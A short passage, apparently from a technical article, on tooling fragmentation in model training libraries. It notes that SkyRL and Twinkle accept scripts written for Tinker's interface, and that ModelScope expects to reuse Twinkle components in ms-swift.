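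A new tool adds less fragmentation if it accepts existing scripts. SkyRL and Twinkle both accept scripts written for Tinker's interface, though they still add code to maintain. SkyRL's developers reduced that burden by combining two of their earlier libraries into one. ModelScope now has both ms-swift and Twinkle and expects to reuse some of Twinkle's basic components in ms-swift.
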